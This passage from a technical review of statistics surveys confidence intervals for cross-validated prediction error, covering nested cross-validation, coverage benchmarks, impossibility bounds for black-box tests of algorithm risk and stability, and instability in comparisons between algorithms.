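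$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat E_{\text{in}} - R(\tilde f))^2\big]}_{\text{wanted}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat E_{\text{in}} - \hat E_{\text{out}})^2\big]}_{(a)} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat E_{\text{out}} - R(\tilde f))^2\big]}_{(b)}.$$

The squared difference between the two estimates is an unbiased estimate of $(a)$. The sample variance of the losses on the fold, divided by $m$, is an unbiased estimate of $(b)$.

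A single fold says almost nothing. Suppose $\hat E_{\text{in}}$ is 12% and the model gets 15 of 100 examples in the fold wrong. The estimate of $(a)$ is $0.03^2 = 0.0009$ and the estimate of $(b)$ is 0.0013, so the estimated mean squared error is negative. The algorithm therefore averages over many folds and many divisions of the data:

1. Divide the data at random into $k$ folds.
2. For each fold, run $(k-1)$-fold cross-validation on the remaining data, fit one model to all of the remaining data, and test it on the fold. Record the estimates of $(a)$ and $(b)$ and the inner losses.
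3. Repeat with new random divisions. Bates and colleagues used 200.
4. Subtract the average of $(b)$ from the average of $(a)$.

The result is an unbiased estimate of the mean squared error of $(k-1)$-fold cross-validation on $N(k-1)/k$ examples. Multiplying it by $(k-1)/k$ adjusts it to the full sample size, but the adjusted estimate is not exactly unbiased. Bates and colleagues also keep the resulting standard error between the usual one and $\sqrt k$ times that value. The upper limit is the standard error that $N/k$ independent losses would give.

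The interval is centred on the average of the inner losses, corrected for training size. The inner models train on $N(k-2)/k$ examples, so their risk is usually higher than that of the final model, which trains on all $N$. The gap between the nested and the ordinary cross-validation estimates measures the drop in risk from $N(k-2)/k$ to $N(k-1)/k$ examples. If the risk has the form $a + b/n$ for $n$ training examples, the further drop from $N(k-1)/k$ to $N$ examples is $(k-2)/k$ times as large. The correction is therefore the gap times $1 + (k-2)/k$, which is 1.8 times the gap with ten folds.

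This does not contradict Bengio and Grandvalet, because the method uses many more fits than one run of cross-validation and estimates a different quantity. The mean squared error it estimates includes the bias from training on fewer examples and the variation in the refitted model's risk. Bates and colleagues chose the refitted model's risk as their target because the holdout identity let them estimate this error, and they did not know how to obtain a similar estimate for the algorithm risk. Their theorem on least squares had shown, however, that cross-validation estimates the algorithm risk more precisely.

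### How much wider the intervals have to be

In the simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, nominal 90% intervals missed 31% of the time, and the usual variance estimate was about 2.65 times too small. By the normal approximation, an underestimate of that size alone produces a 31% miss rate, so the excess misses occurred because the intervals were too narrow.

The table below gives results for intervals with a nominal miss rate of 10%, all from 10-fold cross-validation. The target is the risk of the model refitted to all the data. "Split" means testing on 20% of the data and then refitting to all of it. Widths are relative to the usual cross-validation interval, and each miss rate is the sum of the rounded rates for the two sides.

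| Data and model | Examples | Usual: missed | Nested: missed | Split: missed | Nested: width | Split: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, 20 features, best possible error 33% | 100 | 18% | 8% | 13% | 1.23 | 2.23 |
| Logistic, 20 features, best possible error 23% | 100 | 14% | 5% | 20% | 1.47 | 2.25 |
| Sparse logistic, 1,000 features | 90 | 28% | 13% | 16% | 1.53 | 2.24 |
| Sparse logistic, 1,000 features | 200 | 21% | 8% | 13% | 1.66 | 2.26 |
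| Sparse logistic, 1,000 correlated features | 90 | 30% | 13% | 19% | 1.80 | 2.25 |
| Lasso, 500 features | 50 | 22% | 12% | 22% | 1.27 | 2.33 |
| Lasso, 500 features | 100 | 27% | 5% | 15% | 1.89 | 2.20 |
| Crime rates of US communities | 50 | 24% | 14% | 34% | 2.82 | 1.77 |
| Crime rates of US communities | 100 | 17% | 9% | 25% | 1.46 | 2.05 |
| Corn or oats from radar images | 50 | 14% | 8% | 35% | 1.21 | 1.89 |
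| Corn or oats from radar images | 100 | 12% | 9% | 19% | 1.52 | 2.00 |

The last four rows come from real data sets. Bates and colleagues drew small samples from each and used the many remaining examples to measure the fitted model's true error.

Nested cross-validation had a miss rate closer to 10% than the usual interval did in almost every row, and where it was off by several points, it was often too cautious. Its interval was also narrower than the split interval in all but one row. A split that holds out 20% of the data for testing has a fifth as many test losses, so its interval is about $\sqrt5 = 2.24$ times as wide as the usual one. Even so, on the crime data with 50 communities, the split interval lay entirely below the true error 33% of the time, because a test set of only 10 communities easily misses the few with large errors.

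The nested intervals covered the algorithm risk about as often as they covered the refitted model's risk. For the sparse logistic model with 90 examples and uncorrelated features, they missed the algorithm risk 14% of the time.

The usual interval's coverage improves as the sample grows. For least squares with 20 features, coverage was poor until the sample reached about 400. With ten examples per feature, the miss rate was still about 15%, compared with the nominal 10%. Bates and colleagues expect the usual interval to cover better with more examples per feature and with stronger penalties on the coefficients, but they leave open exactly when an analyst needs the nested version. The large-sample theorems do not answer this question, because their stability conditions may fail in samples this small or with this many features.

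Nested cross-validation can be impractical for models that are slow to train. With ten folds, each random division of the data needs 10 models that leave out one fold and 45 that leave out two. With 200 divisions, that makes 11,000 fits, compared with 10 for ordinary cross-validation. The fits took between 6 and 46 seconds altogether in these simulations, but they would take 15 months on one machine for a model that takes an hour to train.

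The method also applies only to metrics that average a loss over examples, so it does not directly cover the AUC or the treatment-benefit measure that Cai and colleagues studied.

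## How often do the intervals cover in large comparisons?

The theorems behind these intervals apply to large samples, under conditions that an analyst can rarely check for a particular algorithm. Experiments can measure how often the intervals contain a known target at ordinary sample sizes.

### How a coverage experiment works

A coverage experiment needs a population large enough to measure the value each interval should contain (its target), such as a very large data set or a program that generates as many examples as needed. The experimenter draws a small sample, runs the interval method on it as an analyst would, and measures the target on other examples from the population. After repeating this with several hundred fresh samples, the experimenter estimates the coverage as the share of intervals that contained their target.

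Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues drew 500 samples for each combination of problem, sample size, algorithm and loss. The samples did not overlap, because overlap would have made the repetitions dependent. The largest samples had 10,000 examples each, and they kept another 100,000 examples to measure true performance, so each problem needed 5.1 million examples.

They measured how often each interval covered up to three targets. For the model risk, they fitted the algorithm to the whole sample and tested that model on the 100,000 examples. They used the average of the 500 model risks as the algorithm risk. For the $k$-fold test error, they tested all the fold models in the same way. An interval may cover the $k$-fold test error at the intended rate but be too narrow for the other two targets, so two studies can disagree about the same method simply because they chose different targets.

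The verdict also depends on how precisely the experimenter knows the truth. Suppose an interval uses $N$ held-out losses and has exactly 95% coverage, but the experimenter measures the target on $V$ other examples. The measurement has its own sampling error, and the apparent coverage is on average

$$2\Phi\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{1+N/V}}\right) - 1.$$

When the true performance is estimated from 100,000 examples, a 95% interval with exact coverage appears to cover 94.9% of the time for samples of 1,000 and 93.8% for samples of 10,000. The apparent coverage falls to 83.4% if the truth is estimated from only as many examples as the interval. Cai and colleagues kept this error small in a simulation with samples of 90 by measuring the algorithm risk as the average error of 5,000 fitted models on 200,000 generated examples.

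Coverage alone isn't enough to rank methods, because a very wide interval always contains its target. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues therefore also divided each method's median interval width by the standard deviation of its error estimate. This ratio is about 3.92 for a well-calibrated 95% interval.

### Thirteen methods on nineteen problems

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues used nine regression and ten classification problems. Higgs was the only public data set they found large enough, so they simulated the other 18 problems. For seven of these, they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on the rows of a real table, written out as text, and had it generate new rows. To check the simulated data, they trained random forests on the simulated and the real versions. For the Adult data set, forests trained on simulated rows had an error rate of 16% on real rows, compared with 14% for forests trained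 on real rows. They simulated three more problems using correlations estimated from medical data, and eight using simple formulas.

The experiments tested all 13 methods on linear or logistic regression, with and without a ridge penalty, and on decision trees and random forests. They tested only the three best methods on boosted trees, neural networks and the Lasso. The sample sizes were 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000, but the methods needing the most computation ran only on the smallest. The experiments took 135.7 years of single-processor computing time.

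Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues used squared error and 0-1 loss in their main comparison, and left out three regression problems on which every method did badly. They kept methods with average coverage of at least 85% and median width of at most eight standard deviations, which excluded four bootstrap methods and two versions of Austern and Zhou's variance estimate. They also found that Austern and Zhou's published formula makes the standard error too large by a factor of $\sqrt2$, and used a corrected version.

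Two more methods were eliminated at the next stage. The first was Dietterich's interval from five repetitions of 2-fold cross-validation, which trains each model on half the data. For random forests, its coverage was about 90% on small samples and fell sharply as the samples grew. The second, a bootstrap that runs leave-one-out cross-validation on every resample, had acceptable coverage but needed more than 30,000 model fits for 500 examples.

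Five methods remained. The table gives their results, with running times for a random forest of 50 trees:

| Method | Fits | Seconds, 100 examples | Seconds, 10,000 examples | Coverage of model and algorithm risk | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single 90–10 split | 1 | 0.17 | 2.5 | about 91% on average | much wider than 10-fold |
| 10-fold cross-validation, usual interval | 10 | 1.7 | 25 | somewhat too low, poor for decision trees | narrow |
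| Nadeau and Bengio's corrected interval, 25 splits | 25 | 4.1 | 60 | close to 95% | moderate |
| Nadeau and Bengio's conservative interval, 10 repetitions | 105 | 17 | 105 | close to 95%, slightly better than the corrected interval | somewhat wider than the corrected interval |
| Nested cross-validation, 3 repetitions | 75 | 12 | 120 | close to 95% for simple algorithms, worse for neural networks | slightly too wide on small samples |

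The conservative interval estimates the variance by evaluating the algorithm separately on two halves of the data. In the benchmark, such intervals were only somewhat wider than the others, although Bates and colleagues had expected them to be much too wide. The method fits 105 models, more than nested cross-validation, but takes less time on large samples because most of those models are trained on half the data.

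Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend different methods for small and large samples:

- For up to about 100 examples, they suggest nested cross-validation with five folds and at least 25 repetitions (625 fits), or the conservative interval with 25 repetitions and at least ten splits in each half (510 fits).
- For larger samples, they suggest the corrected interval with at least 25 random 90–10 splits, or the conservative interval with ten repetitions and five splits in each half.

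Using too few repetitions can undo the benefit of a computationally intensive method. With three repetitions, nested cross-validation often produced an unusable variance estimate and fell back on the limits that Bates and colleagues set for the standard error. This happened for almost every neural network. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues tested neural networks only on samples of 5,000 and did not check whether a few more repetitions would have solved the problem.

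### Where coverage failed

The three omitted problems had outcomes with extreme outliers, strongly correlated inputs, or both. In one of them, the outcome was unrelated to the inputs and included the exponential of a normal variable. Even the interval from a single 90–10 split had poor coverage on this problem for every algorithm. The derivation of that interval doesn't require the algorithm to be stable, so the poor coverage probably comes from the normal approximation, which fails when a small test set misses the few huge squared errors. On another problem, a protein data set, coverage was poor only for linear and ridge regression, and it got worse with more data for ridge regression.

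Capping the squared error at its 90% quantile improved coverage considerably on these problems. Outliers also affected the width of the intervals. On several regression problems with 10,000 examples, most single-split intervals were narrow, but a few were extremely wide.

The loss also affected coverage on other problems. Percentage error divides by the true outcome, so it becomes unstable when outcomes can be close to zero. Coverage was poor on two such problems. Among the classification losses, log-loss, the only unbounded one, had the worst coverage.

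The usual cross-validation interval performed worst for decision trees, where its coverage of the model risk fell as the number of folds rose and was lowest for leave-one-out. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues suggest that their untuned trees may have been especially sensitive to single training examples, an instability that the limit theorem of Bayle and colleagues excludes. More repetitions also lowered the corrected interval's coverage for trees at 10,000 examples. On data with 500 examples and 100 to 6,400 input variables, the three best methods had stable coverage for both the Lasso and random forests.

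The results for the three targets partly match the theory. The usual cross-validation interval had stable coverage of the $k$-fold test error. For algorithms that keep improving with more data, however, its coverage of the model risk and the algorithm risk fell as the sample size grew, because training on fewer examples biases the estimate. The interval from a split that trains on two thirds of the data likewise kept covering the risk of the tested model, but not the risk of the model refitted to all the data.

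Every method covered the model risk and the algorithm risk about equally often, and Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues conclude that their recommended methods suit both targets. Whether an error estimate came closer to the model risk or the algorithm risk depended on the algorithm and perhaps the data, not on the interval method. These experiments used the same examples for both training and testing, so there were never many more held-out losses than training examples. The results don't carry over to a small training set with an enormous test set.

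### The study of 2,047 data sets

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reports much lower coverage. The paper is mainly about data leakage, where information from the test data influences the model or the choice of model. One of its 29 experiments checks cross-validation intervals on 2,047 tables for two-class classification, with a median of 1,901 rows.

For each data set, Roth withheld a random half of the rows, ran 5-fold cross-validation on the rest, and checked whether the interval contained the AUC measured on the withheld half. Across about 1,833 data sets, the nominal 95% intervals contained this AUC about 55% of the time on average (56.3% for logistic regression, 54.6% for random forests and 54.5% for decision trees). Replacing the multiplier 1.96 with 2.78, the value from Student's t distribution for five folds, raised average coverage to 70.4%.

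Roth calculated the standard error for these intervals from the five fold AUCs, not from individual examples, by dividing their standard deviation by $\sqrt5$. A standard deviation estimated from five numbers is very uncertain, so the multiplier 1.96 is too small. If the fold AUCs were independent and normal, and the interval had no other problems, its coverage would be 87.8% instead of the nominal 95%.

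The target AUC is also noisy. It is measured on the withheld half, which has as many rows as the half used for cross-validation, so it has about as much sampling error as the cross-validation estimate. Together with the small multiplier, this noise would reduce the apparent coverage of an otherwise sound interval to about 76%. With the t multiplier, the same noise would reduce coverage to about 88%.

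More data would not raise either figure, because there are always five folds and the withheld half grows in proportion to the dataset. This may help explain why Roth found coverage of 56% or 57% in every size group, from under 200 rows to over 5,000. Roth interprets this consistency as a structural property of the variance estimate.

That still leaves a gap of about 20 points. Part of it probably comes from retraining, since the withheld rows were not used to measure the average AUC of the models from the five folds. O'Connell and Speiser also note that the retraining variance need not vanish for the AUC. But retraining should matter little for logistic regression on thousands of rows, so the low coverage for large tables remains partly unexplained.

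Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues tested the intervals under more favorable conditions in almost every respect. They excluded the AUC, computed the usual interval's standard error from all $N$ held-out losses, and measured the true value on 100,000 examples. They also repeated each problem 500 times, which shows which problems cause the failures. Roth's tables each contribute only one interval per algorithm, so the 55% is an average over many different problems. The per-fold t interval had coverage near 95% in Bayle and colleagues' experiments, but the algorithms there were stable and the target was measured precisely.

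Roth then compared six intervals on 1,761 data sets, with three repetitions of cross-validation on each:

| Interval | Logistic regression | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Per-fold standard error, multiplier 1.96 | 61.4% | 57.2% |
| Per-fold standard error, t multiplier | 74.6% | 71.5% |
| Nadeau and Bengio's correction | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Corrected resampled t | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Bootstrap of the whole cross-validation, 500 resamples | 66.9% | 22.4% |
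| Fold standard deviation, not divided by $\sqrt5$ | 87.4% | 86.5% |

Roth recommends the interval in the last row and calls it Conservative-Z. Nadeau and Bengio's Conservative-Z, which did well in the benchmark, is a quite different method. Roth's version widens the usual per-fold interval by a factor of $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24. It would cover 98.8% of the time if the fold AUCs were independent and normal and the target were known exactly. It covered only 87% of the time here, which is another sign that the comparison was demanding.

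Roth attributes the 22.4% coverage for bootstrapped decision trees to the instability of trees, but duplicate rows are a likelier cause. A bootstrap sample contains many rows more than once, and with ordinary 5-fold cross-validation about 55% of the test rows also have a copy in the training folds. A fully grown tree memorises the labels of these rows, so the resampled AUCs are too high and the interval lies above the true value. Logistic regression can't memorise single rows so easily, and its bootstrap coverage was 66.9%. In another of Roth's experiments, adding copies of test rows to the training data also inflated the AUC much more for decision trees than for logistic regression. The bootstrap method that Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues tested with leave-one-out avoids the problem by leaving out all copies of an example together.

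### What the comparisons agree on

When the usual cross-validation interval fails, it is mostly too narrow for the model in use or for the algorithm's average model. Bates and colleagues, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, and Roth all found this, with coverage falling short by anywhere from a few percentage points to 40. Coverage is best for stable algorithms and worst for methods that react strongly to single examples or involve random tuning.

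Intervals can still cover too rarely when their target depends on the fitted models. *Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity* (2026) simulated data with no signal and compared models by cross-validation on 1,000 or 2,000 examples. Intervals that ignored the correlation between folds contained their data-dependent target only 85.5% to 92.75% of the time, with the lowest coverage for random forests. Including an estimate of that correlation, which took 500 repetitions, brought coverage to between 94.2% and 95.8%.

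The better intervals generally require more model fits, and using too few lowers coverage. In the simulation by Cai and colleagues, one bootstrap interval took 8,000 fits, and coverage dropped substantially when they used 20 bootstrap samples instead of 400. In the same simulation, nested cross-validation intervals covered the fitted model's risk 91% of the time, a little below the nominal 95%.

A single split gives a wide interval and leaves less data for training, but these drawbacks shrink as the dataset grows. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues tested sizes only up to 10,000 examples, and they consider a single split increasingly reasonable beyond that.

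## Can an interval for an algorithm's average error do without assumptions?

The Clopper–Pearson interval covers a fitted classifier's error rate at least 95% of the time, whatever algorithm produced the classifier. An interval for the algorithm risk cannot offer the same guarantee and still be informative unless the dataset is many times larger than the training size of interest. Luo and Barber proved this for every method whose only information about the algorithm comes from running it.

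### Running an algorithm without reading its code

Luo and Barber call such methods black-box tests, adapting the definition from Kim and Barber's *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (2021). The analyst has $N$ examples from an unknown population and can run the algorithm but not read its code. In each round, the analyst builds a training set by any means, such as subsampling the data or inventing new examples, then picks a random seed and runs the algorithm. The analyst may examine the fitted model in full and use it to plan the next round. After finitely many rounds, the analyst gives a verdict, so the definition excludes any question that would take infinitely many runs to answer, such as how much harm the worst possible extra training example could do. Cross-validation, the bootstrap and nested cross-validation all fit the definition.

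The test assesses whether the algorithm risk at training size $n$ lies below a threshold $\tau$. A valid test wrongly certifies an algorithm with probability at most $\alpha$, for every algorithm and every population. An interval with guaranteed coverage would provide such a test, because the analyst could certify the algorithm whenever the whole interval lies below $\tau$. Any limit on these tests therefore also applies to the intervals.

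### Where the limit comes from

A trick algorithm shows why the data run out. Let $R$ be the algorithm risk of an honest algorithm, with $R < \tau$, and let $R_{\max}$ be the highest risk that any model could have. The trick algorithm behaves exactly like the honest one unless its training set contains a special example, in which case it returns the worst possible model. If each example is special with probability $p$, the trick algorithm's risk is approximately

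$$(1-p)^n R + \big[1-(1-p)^n\big]R_{\max}.$$

We can choose $p$ so that this equals $\tau$, which means that $(1-p)^n = (R_{\max}-\tau)/(R_{\max}-R)$. A valid test may then certify the trick algorithm at most a share $\alpha$ of the time. But the analyst's $N$ examples contain no special one with probability $(1-p)^N$, and the two algorithms then produce identical results. The analyst could expose the trick by inventing the special example, but if there are infinitely many possible examples, some choice of special example will almost certainly escape the search. The probability of certifying the honest algorithm, called the power of the test, therefore satisfies

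$$\text{power} \le \alpha\left(\frac{R_{\max}-R}{R_{\max}-\tau}\right)^{N/n}.$$

Luo and Barber's exact bound, which applies to losses with a known upper limit, has the same form but replaces $\tau$ with the slightly larger $\tau\big(1 + (1/\alpha - 1)/N\big)$. If the loss has no upper limit, the power never exceeds $\alpha$, however large $N$ is, because the trick model's loss can be so large that even a vanishingly rare special example raises the average above $\tau$.

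### A numerical case

Suppose an algorithm trained on 900 examples has an algorithm risk of 8%, and the analyst wants to show at the 5% level that the risk is below 20%. Suppose also that every input has one correct label, so the worst model is always wrong and $R_{\max} = 1$. With 1,000 examples in total, as in 10-fold cross-validation, the power is at most 5.9%. Certifying algorithms at random 5% of the time, without using the data, would give a power of 5%. Even an algorithm that never made a mistake would be certified at most 6.4% of the time.

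The table compares this bound with the power of a simple test. The test divides the data into separate batches of 901 examples and, in each batch, fits a model to 900 examples and checks it on the last one. The predictions on these last examples are independent, and each is wrong with probability equal to the algorithm risk, so the analyst can compare the number of mistakes with a binomial distribution.

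| Examples | Multiple of the training size | Highest possible power | Power of the batch test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| 4,500 | 5 | 10% | 9% |
| 9,000 | 10 | 20% | 18% |
| 18,000 | 20 | 82% | 38% |

Luo and Barber prove that the batch test's power nearly matches the bound when there are few batches, here up to 13, so cross-validation or resampling could not do much better without giving up the guarantee.

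Evaluating one fitted model is far easier and requires no assumptions about the algorithm. If the analyst trains on 900 of the 1,000 examples and the model's true error rate is 8%, an exact binomial test on the other 100 has about a 97% chance of showing that the rate is below 20%.

The analyst could also ask about a smaller training size. With 1,000 examples, a training size of 50 gives the same ratio as the last row of the table, but a model trained on so few examples will probably be worse. Luo and Barber compare this with the trade-off between prediction and inference that Rinaldo and colleagues described for sample splitting.

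Despite the theorem, the usual intervals can work for ordinary algorithms. In the benchmark by Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, several of them covered the algorithm risk about 95% of the time. An analyst who relies on such results assumes that the algorithm has no rare failures that the data did not trigger. A training procedure that diverges when its data include an extreme value that occurs once in 10,000 examples would behave much like the trick algorithm.

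### Why assuming stability does not help

Luo and Barber prove that some stability assumptions do not raise the bound on power, even though the trick algorithm is very sensitive to a single training example. Their stability parameter $\beta_2$ is the root mean square change in a new example's loss when one training example is removed. Let $\beta_1$ be the average absolute change. For losses between 0 and $B$, the bound stays the same even if the test only has to be valid for algorithms with $\beta_1 \le 2B/n$, or only for those with $\beta_2 \le 2B/\sqrt n$. With 0-1 loss and 900 training examples, knowing that removing one example changes whether the model is right on at most 0.22% of new examples, on average, therefore does not raise the bound.

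The trick algorithm meets this condition because removing an example affects it only if that example was the only special one in the training set. The probability of that is $p(1-p)^{n-1}$, which is at most about $0.37/n$.

Stability makes the algorithm risk easier to test only when $\beta_1$ is of smaller order than $1/n$ or $\beta_2$ is of smaller order than $1/\sqrt n$. Luo and Barber call this the consistency regime, because the model risk then hardly differs from the algorithm risk. They find no level of stability at which the algorithm risk is easier to test but still distinct from the model risk. They add that even fairly simple algorithms often vary too much for this regime.

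### How this fits with the cross-validation theorems

The 2020 theorem by Bayle and colleagues gives valid cross-validation intervals under loss stability, a weaker condition than the stability in Luo and Barber's consistency regime. The two results are compatible because Bayle's intervals target the average risk of the $k$ fitted models, while Luo and Barber's result concerns the algorithm's average risk over training sets. Suppose a special training example raises the loss by the same amount on every new example, a change that loss stability ignores. If none of the $N$ training examples is special, none of the $k$ models has the raised loss, and the interval correctly covers their average risk. But it gives no information about the algorithm's higher risk on training sets that contain a special example.

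Austern and Zhou's theorem concerns the algorithm risk, but Luo and Barber point out that its main stability condition roughly amounts to $\beta_2$ being of smaller order than $1/\sqrt n$, which is the consistency regime. Both cross-validation theorems are also asymptotic and apply only to algorithms that meet their conditions, whereas Luo and Barber ask for a guarantee at a given sample size for every algorithm.

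### Testing stability from data

An analyst who relies on these theorems would like to check that the algorithm is stable. Kim and Barber studied whether this is possible without reading the code. They call an algorithm $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-stable if

$$\mathbb{P}\big(|\hat f_n(X) - \hat f_{n-1}(X)| > \varepsilon\big) \le \delta,$$

where $\hat f_{n-1}$ is the model fitted without one of the training examples and $X$ is a new input. Their test uses batches again. In each batch, the analyst fits the model with and without one example, compares the two predictions on a new input, and counts the changes larger than $\varepsilon$.

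In a later paper, Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, add a limit on computing. If the true probability of a large change is $\delta^*$ and the analyst can afford $M$ training runs of size $n$, the power of any universally valid test is at most

$$\alpha\left(\frac{1-\delta^*}{1-\delta}\right)^{M}.$$

When the labels can take infinitely many values, the same bound holds with $N/n$ in place of $M$. Suppose $\delta = 5\%$ and the algorithm is perfectly stable, so $\delta^* = 0$. Ten training runs give a power of at most 8.4%, however much data there is. A power of 80% requires at least 54 runs and, with infinitely many possible labels, a dataset at least 54 times the training size. With only two possible labels, the analyst can try both, and the limit depends on the number of inputs, so unlabelled examples also count. Luo and Barber conclude that, if the data are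 limited, exhaustive search is essentially the only universally valid way to certify stability.

The cross-validation theorems make the stronger assumption that the instability shrinks as the sample grows. If the data or the computing budget is only a fixed multiple of the training size, a valid test cannot reliably show even that the instability is below a constant.

Finding evidence of instability takes much less data. If an algorithm is stable with $\delta = 5\%$, a single batch shows a large change at most 5% of the time, so a large change in one batch is significant at the 5% level.

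Analysts can also avoid the limits by using what they know about the algorithm. Ridge regression and nearest-neighbour methods are provably stable, and averaging models fitted to random subsamples makes other algorithms more stable, though it reduces accuracy somewhat if the subsamples are small. Luo and Barber suggest studying cases where only part of the algorithm is a black box, such as a simple regression on features constructed by a complex method. They leave open how to treat stability of the loss, which the cross-validation theorems use, together with stability of the predictions.

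### Which of two algorithms is better?

Comparing two algorithms is subject to the same limits, because a pair of algorithms can be treated as one algorithm that returns two predictions. If the loss of this combined algorithm is a constant minus the difference between the two original losses, asking which algorithm is better is the same as asking whether the combined risk is below that constant. For two algorithms whose risks differ by $\Delta$, Luo and Barber's bound is approximately

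$$\text{power} \le \alpha\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{\Delta_{\max}}\right)^{N/n},$$

where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest possible difference between the risks of two models.

Suppose one algorithm's error rate is 2 percentage points lower than another's and $\Delta_{\max} = 1$. With 1,000 examples and a training size of 900, a universally valid test detects the difference at most 5.2% of the time. For this limit to reach 80%, the number of examples must be about 140 times the training size. Assuming that both algorithms are stable does not change these limits outside the consistency regime.

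Comparing fitted models avoids this problem, because a paired interval on a separate test set works for any two fixed models. The cross-validation theorem also applies to the difference between two algorithms' $k$-fold test errors if that difference is stable enough. For the stable algorithms in Bayle and colleagues' 2020 experiments, their cross-validation test had a false positive rate below the nominal 5% and detected real differences more often than competing tests.

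They then made two of the regression methods less stable on the flight data by cutting the neural network's penalty from 100 to the software's default of 0.0001 and letting the random forest's trees grow to a depth of six. The intervals for each method on its own still had good coverage. But when they tested whether the network was better than the forest, every test except the one based on a single held-out set produced too many false positives.

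The contrast arises because flight delays vary for many reasons that neither model can predict. This variation dominates a single model's loss, so the effect of retraining is relatively small. The variation mostly cancels in the difference between the two models' losses, where the effect of retraining is no longer relatively small. Bayle and colleagues confirmed that the cross-validated difference varied much more than their theorem predicts, while the error of each single method varied about as much as predicted. They suspect that instability also explains why the other tests failed, but those tests have no guarantee even for stable algorithms.

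### Two nearly identical fits

Bayle and colleagues (2025) show that this problem can occur even with simple methods and well-behaved data, using a comparison of two Lasso fits with slightly different penalties. They call a comparison relatively stable if the ratio $r = n\gamma/\bar\sigma_n^2$ tends to zero, as the cross-validation theorem requires, but for these two fits the ratio grows. They first prove this for soft-thresholding, which moves each least squares coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and sets it to zero if it would change sign. They then show that the Lasso's coefficients are close enough to the soft-thresholded ones for the result to carry over.

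Their simulation shows how little noise is left in such a comparison. The outcome depends on ten independent standard normal inputs, four with non-zero coefficients, plus noise with a standard deviation $\omega$ of 10. The two fits have penalties of $\sqrt n$ and $\sqrt n + 1$. In large samples their non-zero coefficients differ by $1/n$ each, so the difference between their squared errors on a new example is about $2\varepsilon/n$ times a sum of four inputs with plus or minus signs, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise. Its variance is

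$$\frac{4\omega^2 \times 4}{n^2} = \frac{1600}{n^2}.$$

At $n = 900$ that gives a standard deviation of 0.044, compared with 141 for the squared error of either fit alone. A change from retraining can be large relative to 0.044 even if it is negligible relative to 141.

Bayle and colleagues ran 10-fold cross-validation on samples of 100 to 100,000 examples. For a single fit, the error of the cross-validation estimate had the distribution the theorem predicts. For the comparison, the error still looked normal but varied more than predicted, and the estimated variance was too small, so the intervals were too narrow. The results were the same for the Lasso when the penalty was chosen by a further round of cross-validation, as is usual. Collecting more data does not help, since $r$ grows with the sample size.

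Some comparisons don't have this problem. In the simulations, two ridge regressions with slightly different penalties were relatively stable, because ridge never sets a coefficient to exactly zero, so there is no threshold that a single example could push an estimate across. Soft-thresholding was also stable when all ten true coefficients were non-zero, but one true coefficient of zero is enough to make the comparison unstable.

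The proofs cover only linear models with independent normal inputs. Bayle and colleagues argue that this restriction makes the result stronger, because the comparison fails even under the most favourable conditions. They leave open whether relative instability always makes the intervals invalid, and they offer no simple way to check a given comparison.

A safe alternative requires only that each algorithm be stable on its own. The analyst computes a 97.5% interval for each algorithm, $[L_1, U_1]$ and $[L_2, U_2]$, and reports $[L_1 - U_2,\; U_1 - L_2]$ for the difference. In large samples, each interval misses its target at most 2.5% of the time, so the combined interval covers the difference at least 95% of the time. The combined interval is wide because it does not account for the noise that the two losses share. In the simulated example with 1,000 examples, it would extend about 20 units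 on either side, too wide to separate two such similar fits, while the interval from the theorem would extend about 0.003.

Lei describes a related difficulty in choosing between models. The best parametric model and a slightly larger one that overfits both have estimation errors of order $1/\sqrt n$, and if they are tested on a number of examples proportional to $n$, the probability of picking the wrong one does not tend to zero. Cross-validation can overcome this if the analyst fits the models on a vanishing fraction of the data and tests them on the rest. Alternatively, the analyst can report the set of all models whose risk is statistically indistinguishable from the lowest. Lei shows that choosing the simplest model in this set can find the right one in problems where ordinary $k$-fold cross-validation fails.
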